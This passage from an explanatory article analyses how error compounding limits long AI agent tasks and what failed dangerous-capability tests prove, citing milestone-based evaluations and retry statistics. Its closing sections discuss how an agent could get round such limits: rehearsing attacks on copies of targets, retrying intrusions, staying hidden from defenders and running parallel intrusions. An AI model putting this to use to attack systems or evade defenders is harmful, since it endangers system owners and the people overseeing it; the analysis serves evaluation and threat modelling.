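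Khanal and colleagues also looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent suddenly starts using its tools in a disorganised way. The strongest models had meltdowns most often, in up to 19% of runs. The researchers attribute this to those models' more ambitious strategies.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a success signal. Mittal varied the number of steps and the length of the input, and Khanal and colleagues varied the task and the agent's memory. METR's tasks differ in many ways besides the feedback they provide. Software tasks often come with tests that an agent can run, yet scores on them fell the most in Khanal and colleagues' study. The longer software tasks may have been much harder, so this drop doesn't show that feedback is useless.

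A clean experiment would give the same agents the same tasks at several lengths and vary only whether they learn that a step has failed. Cuadron and Gupta came close by telling coding agents only that their work was wrong. The agents repaired many more mistakes, but the experiment didn't measure how the hazard rate changed with task length.

### What a failed safety test proves

Error compounding also affects how evaluators interpret tests of dangerous capabilities. An agent may complete a long task too rarely for anyone to measure its success rate directly. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore divided such tasks into milestones. They started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, ran it several times and estimated its chance of reaching the next one. Multiplying these chances gives an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the whole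 task.

Multiplying the success rates for each milestone gives the chance of completing the task in one uninterrupted run. If an agent has a 10% chance at each of four milestones, that chance is one in 10,000. On average, an agent that has to start over after every failure needs about 11,000 attempts at single milestones to finish, while an agent that keeps its progress needs 40.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of this difference for an example agent that fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. From these failures, an evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within a certain number of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. That number is 169 if each failure resets all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A computer-assisted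 proof raises the 169 to 185.

The two limits differ so much because 40 failures don't prove that the agent can never succeed. An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone would still fail all 40 tests 2.5% of the time, so the evaluator can't rule out that success rate with 97.5% confidence.

With full resets, the agent has to pass all four milestones in a row. At 8.8% each, the chance of passing all four from any one starting point is about one in 16,600. A series of 169 attempts has 166 possible starting points, so the total risk is at most 1%.

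If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough to complete the task. The risk that it has done so exceeds 1% at the eleventh attempt and reaches 47% by the fortieth. By the 169th, it has almost certainly completed the task.

Evaluators need far more evidence to rule out success when an agent keeps its progress between attempts. Suppose they want to limit the agent's chance of success to one in 10,000 over a million attempts at four milestones. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, they would need about 1,200 failed tests if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

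The 40 failures come from a real evaluation in which two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone of a task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues estimated the chance of success in one complete run at below one in 2,700. They made no claim about repeated attempts, so the new calculation doesn't contradict theirs.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say their result assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failures would break this assumption, and so would one whose attempts share a hidden cause. For example, an agent that succeeds at everything in 10% of campaigns and at nothing in the rest passes two milestones 10% of the time, not the 1% that multiplying the two chances gives.

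The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot bypass any milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone estimates can be lower than an agent's real success rate on the whole task. In such cases, even the limit of 10 attempts could be too high. However, if defenders stop the agent after a few failures, it may not get all the attempts that the calculation allows.

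Many tasks save progress only at some points. If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each milestone, it needs 10 attempts on average to pass one, but about 1,100 to pass three in a row with no checkpoint between them. In 200 attempts, it will almost certainly pass the single milestone but probably fail to complete the three-milestone stretch. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that when the overall risk is low and the number of attempts is large, the longest stretches without a checkpoint largely determine how much testing an evaluator needs. Ideally, nearly all the tests should then go to those stretches.

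### Where the limit still holds

An agent's chance of completing a task depends much less on the total number of steps than on the number that must succeed the first time. If the agent can check and repeat 45 of the steps in the 50-step task until they succeed, and has a 95% chance at each of the other five, it completes the task 77% of the time. Error compounding therefore gives little protection against operations where the agent can clearly tell whether an attempt worked and can try again, such as attacks on copies of smart contracts or on networks where a failure has no consequences.

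An agent may also be able to rehearse a step it can perform only once. It can try an attack on a copy of the target until the attack works, then use it on the real system. If the copy is accurate, this greatly reduces the number of risky steps, but the agent may not be able to copy the defenders or predict how they will react.

Even where errors compound, the limit on task length rises as agents improve. When Ord proposed the half-life model, METR's estimates of the time horizon were doubling about every seven months. Under that model, the hazard rate was halving at the same pace, so longer tasks became feasible at every level of reliability without any improvement in how agents recover from mistakes.

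The error-compounding argument is strongest when one unnoticed or irreversible error ends the operation. If an agent has a 5% chance of completing a step and can attempt it only once, a clear success signal afterwards doesn't improve its odds. Staying hidden is similarly difficult, because an intruder with a 99% chance of escaping notice each day has only about a 3% chance of staying hidden for a year.

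Starting many operations at once can make up for this if they are independent. With 100 independent intrusions, there is a 92% chance that at least one stays hidden for the year. But defenders who discover one intrusion may learn how to find the others, so a single mistake could end them all.
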